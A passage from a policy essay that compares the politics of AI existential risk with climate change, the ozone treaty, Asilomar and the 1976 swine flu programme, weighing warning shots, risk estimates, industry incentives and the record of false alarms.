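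Charney's group worried that the evidence would arrive too late, while Yudkowsky worried that people would see the evidence and not act on it. The climate case gives some support to both worries. The ocean delayed the signal, and Americans remained divided about what it meant even after it became clear.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) similarly distinguishes failing to detect a danger from failing to act on it. One of its examples is the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student accidentally released in 1988. It disabled about a tenth of the early internet within a day and led to the first computer emergency response team. The commentary's example of a failure to act is the birth of genetically edited babies in China in 2018. Scientists had broadly agreed that it was too early to edit human embryos for pregnancy, but they had no binding rule to stop a colleague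 who disagreed.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had some of the effects of an alarm. A bill in Congress, pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agreement between the United States and China to warn each other of serious incidents followed within three months. The Resources essay had already called Anthropic's Mythos model a warning shot because it could disrupt power grids and banks, and expressed hope that policymakers would treat it as one.

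These responses are evidence against the view that no incident could change what companies and governments do. They are much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction that no event would produce general agreement that dangerous AI was close. Congress and President Trump, for example, still had not agreed on stricter rules by December. However, Yudkowsky's claim is hard to refute because he can call any incident that fails to persuade everyone an ambiguous warning sign. A fair test would be whether a single event leads most major governments to accept binding limits, which has not happened so far.

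### Does discounting still matter?

The present value of climate damage a century away is 33 times as high at a discount rate of 1.4 percent as at 5 percent. For damage of $1 trillion ten years away, the present value is $870 billion at the lower rate and $614 billion at the higher one, a ratio of only 1.4.

If the danger from AI is as close as the Resources essay suggests, the debate is mostly about how likely it is. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. The experts' figure justifies spending eight times as much on prevention as the superforecasters' figure does.

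The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using either number. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physical laws, but AI researchers have no such laws. The third is personal judgement, but nobody has a record of judging events this rare.

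Better forecasting won't easily fix the last problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. That result would occur 37 percent of the time if she was right (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 90 percent of the time if the true chance was ten times lower (0.999¹⁰⁰). Even after a hundred completed forecasts, we would have very little evidence about which figure is right.

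This is a strong objection, so nobody should base an expensive policy on the difference between 0.38 and 3 percent. But it doesn't show that the chance is small. The danger from carbon dioxide was real even though Revelle's group couldn't predict its effects quantitatively in 1965.

The Resources essay addresses uncertainty with an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 work on climate change. If the chance of a disaster halves each time its size doubles, the average loss from the larger disaster is the same as from the smaller one, so both matter equally. A government that ignores the unlikely extremes of such a distribution, which economists call fat-tailed, leaves out much of the risk.

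Weitzman's argument is weaker for AI than for climate. Climate scientists could at least use their models to estimate the odds of very high warming. With AI, even the odds of extreme outcomes are a guess, and multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss can make almost any danger look urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an alien invasion, which governments don't worry much about.

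The two sides disagree less about measures with small downsides than about those with large ones. Reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and securing models against theft are worth doing across a wide range of estimates of the risk. A long ban on training larger models is worthwhile only at the higher estimates, particularly if AI could otherwise help cure diseases. Brookings, a Washington research institute, takes a middle position. In an essay, it argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, but that developers will have to deal with the existential ones before they build superintelligence.

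### When the companies give the warnings

The heads of leading AI companies warned about their own products early. In October 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world could not afford to delay its response to AI, and suggested starting with a body like the IPCC, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. By contrast, no head of a major oil company publicly called for action on climate change until John Browne of BP did so in 1997.

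In 2018, Baum considered whether AI companies might spread doubt about superintelligence as oil companies had about warming. He found only hints of this. Some academics were playing down the subject to protect their field's reputation, and a few technology executives had dismissed the danger. But he expected that such a campaign would be very effective, because many of the people best qualified to judge the risk work for the companies that would build the technology. He compared this to asking tobacco growers' own crop scientists whether smoking causes cancer. He also foresaw that companies might express concern in order to look responsible and avoid regulation.

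Events since then fit parts of both forecasts. OpenAI's leaders warned of extinction and its president helped finance a campaign for light regulation, while Anthropic and its chief executive gave money to groups that wanted stricter oversight. The industry is more divided than oil companies were in 1989, and looks more like the chemical industry after DuPont decided to support a treaty. But DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes, and an AI company that slows down has nothing similar to sell.

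The companies' warnings also make some people suspicious. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and that governments have focused on speculative future systems. This overstates how much the law has changed, since most of the EU's AI Act deals with existing uses of AI and the rules on catastrophic risk mostly require disclosure.

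A more important difference from the oil industry is that AI companies can learn things about an unreleased model that no outsider knows. Exxon knew little about the climate in 1982 that the US government did not. If an AI company hid a dangerous result, there might be no public report to contradict the company.

Scientists have sometimes restrained their own work quickly. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other American biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss safeguards, and in June 1976, less than two years after the request, the US government issued rules for the laboratories it funded. Baum and his co-authors discuss the Asilomar meeting as a precedent for AI. But most of the biologists were academics who relied on government grants, and they weren't giving up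 a product investors had already paid for.

### Substitutes and losers

A government that closes a coal plant has to replace the electricity. Most proposals to limit AI would hold back systems that nobody uses yet, so customers would keep the systems they already use. This should make limits on AI cheaper to adopt than limits on carbon, at least for now.

Delay may quickly make limits on AI harder to impose. According to the Resources essay, investors are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on AI profits, and the chipmaker Nvidia is worth over $5 trillion. As more firms rely on each new model, limits will hurt more of them, just as the coal plants that utilities built in the 1980s made later emissions cuts more expensive. Armed forces also have no good substitute for a capability their rivals might acquire. The Montreal negotiators were lenient on halons, which were used in fire extinguishers,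 partly for military reasons, and AI interests armed forces much more.

AI and climate change also differ in who stands to lose. Climate policy threatened miners, drivers and manufacturers who could organise against it, while many victims of warming were poor, foreign or not yet born. AI itself could hurt many current voters. The Resources essay warns that tens of millions of workers might lose their jobs and elect politicians who oppose AI, though its author calls this view "somewhat amateur". Dahlgren notes that in September 2025, 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

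This is probably the strongest reason to expect faster action than on climate. But the rules voters get may not address catastrophe. A law that protects accountants' jobs, for example, would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer network. Local opposition had stopped or delayed about $156 billion of possible data centre investment, according to a report the Resources essay cites, but mostly for reasons such as noise, land and electricity bills.

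Nordic governments made carbon taxes acceptable by exempting the firms they would hurt most. That won't work for catastrophic AI risk, because exempting the largest developers would defeat the law's purpose. Governments could compensate other people instead. The Resources essay suggests wage insurance and a permanent public fund, like those Alaska and Norway created with oil money. It also says that many good energy policies have never got past the research stage.

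### Fewer developers, less time

Nearly everyone burns fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and six of them signed the White House accord in September 2026. In this respect AI looks more like CFCs, where having a few large producers made agreement easier.

The small number of AI developers helps less than it seems to. If five developers stopped and the sixth built a dangerous system, the others' restraint might achieve very little, whereas a cut in carbon emissions does some good even if other countries refuse to join. The number of capable developers could also grow. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that trend continued for another five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of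 about 180. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would then take fewer than 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Laws also take much longer to write than AI models take to build. Carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 4 percent between 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, and 2005, when it took effect. METR's time horizons grew about 200-fold in the three years after GPT-4. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent most of their career on climate, also argues, less formally, that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn than the climate movement did.

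The most hopeful comparison comes from *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, which cites the years of small steps that made solar power cheaper than coal. Those steps took decades, during which emissions nearly doubled. Gradual progress helps when a danger grows gradually, but it might come too late if the risk from AI grows suddenly.

So far AI policy has not been especially slow. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, contrasts forty years of climate institutions with a few underfunded AI institutes and concludes that the world is barely taking loss of control seriously. It would be fairer to compare the two at the same stage. Three years after Hansen's testimony, there was an intergovernmental panel, negotiations on a convention had begun, and three Nordic countries taxed carbon. Three years after the AI warnings of 2023, an international scientific report had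 come out in two editions, and the EU and California had binding rules.

### How often are such warnings wrong?

People study the early climate warnings because they proved right, so anyone who compares AI only with climate partly assumes that the AI warnings are right too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever governments did. Famine on that scale did not happen, and someone who compared AI only with that warning would think it wise to wait.

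Official studies of ignored warnings have the same weakness. The European Environment Agency's first collection, published in 2001, covered only real dangers that authorities had neglected. Its second, published in 2013, had 34 case studies, of which just five included precautionary action. It did have a chapter on false alarms, by Steffen Foss Hansen (not the climatologist James Hansen) and Joel Tickner.

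Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected danger and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that it did not exist. They took that term from the IPCC, where it meant confidence of 67 to 95 percent. To judge each case, they relied on international reviews where these existed, then on national ones, and then on journal articles. They found 88 alleged false alarms:

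| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Global warming, loss of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| A false alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

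Global warming was on the list because two books from the mid-1990s had dismissed it. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not prevent precautionary action.

The best-known criticism was of an earlier version of the review, which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published as a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. The Scientific Alliance, a British group that campaigns against what it sees as excessive precaution, complained in an article on the Cambridge Network website that the review's definition excluded any scare that had not led to regulation. The group also wrongly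 claimed that the review had called the evidence on the MMR vaccine unsettled.

The complaint about the definition is a good one. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict, four (13 percent) were false alarms. If all eleven unregulated alarms were false too, the share would rise to 15 of 43, or 35 percent. If every unsettled case were also false, it would be 47 of 75, or 63 percent. None of these figures is the failure rate for warnings in general, because the list contains only warnings that somebody had already disputed.

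The review provides even less evidence about AI. Most of its cases concern chemicals, food or medicine, which scientists can test on animals or study in large numbers of patients. No study could give high confidence that a system nobody has built would be safe, so a warning about superintelligence would probably stay unsettled under the review's rules. Regulation based on that warning could then never count as a mistake, however much it cost.

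The swine flu case shows how acting on a warning can be a mistake. In January 1976 a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It was similar to the virus that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford's expert advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme that December. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among people who had been vaccinated.

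Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what officials knew. But one member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee did not properly discuss his idea, though by some accounts a few members considered it during a break and rejected it because people might die while the vaccine was being distributed. Governments could similarly build the means to inspect AI models and shut systems down before deciding whether to use them. The same objection would apply if a dangerous system spread faster than officials could respond.
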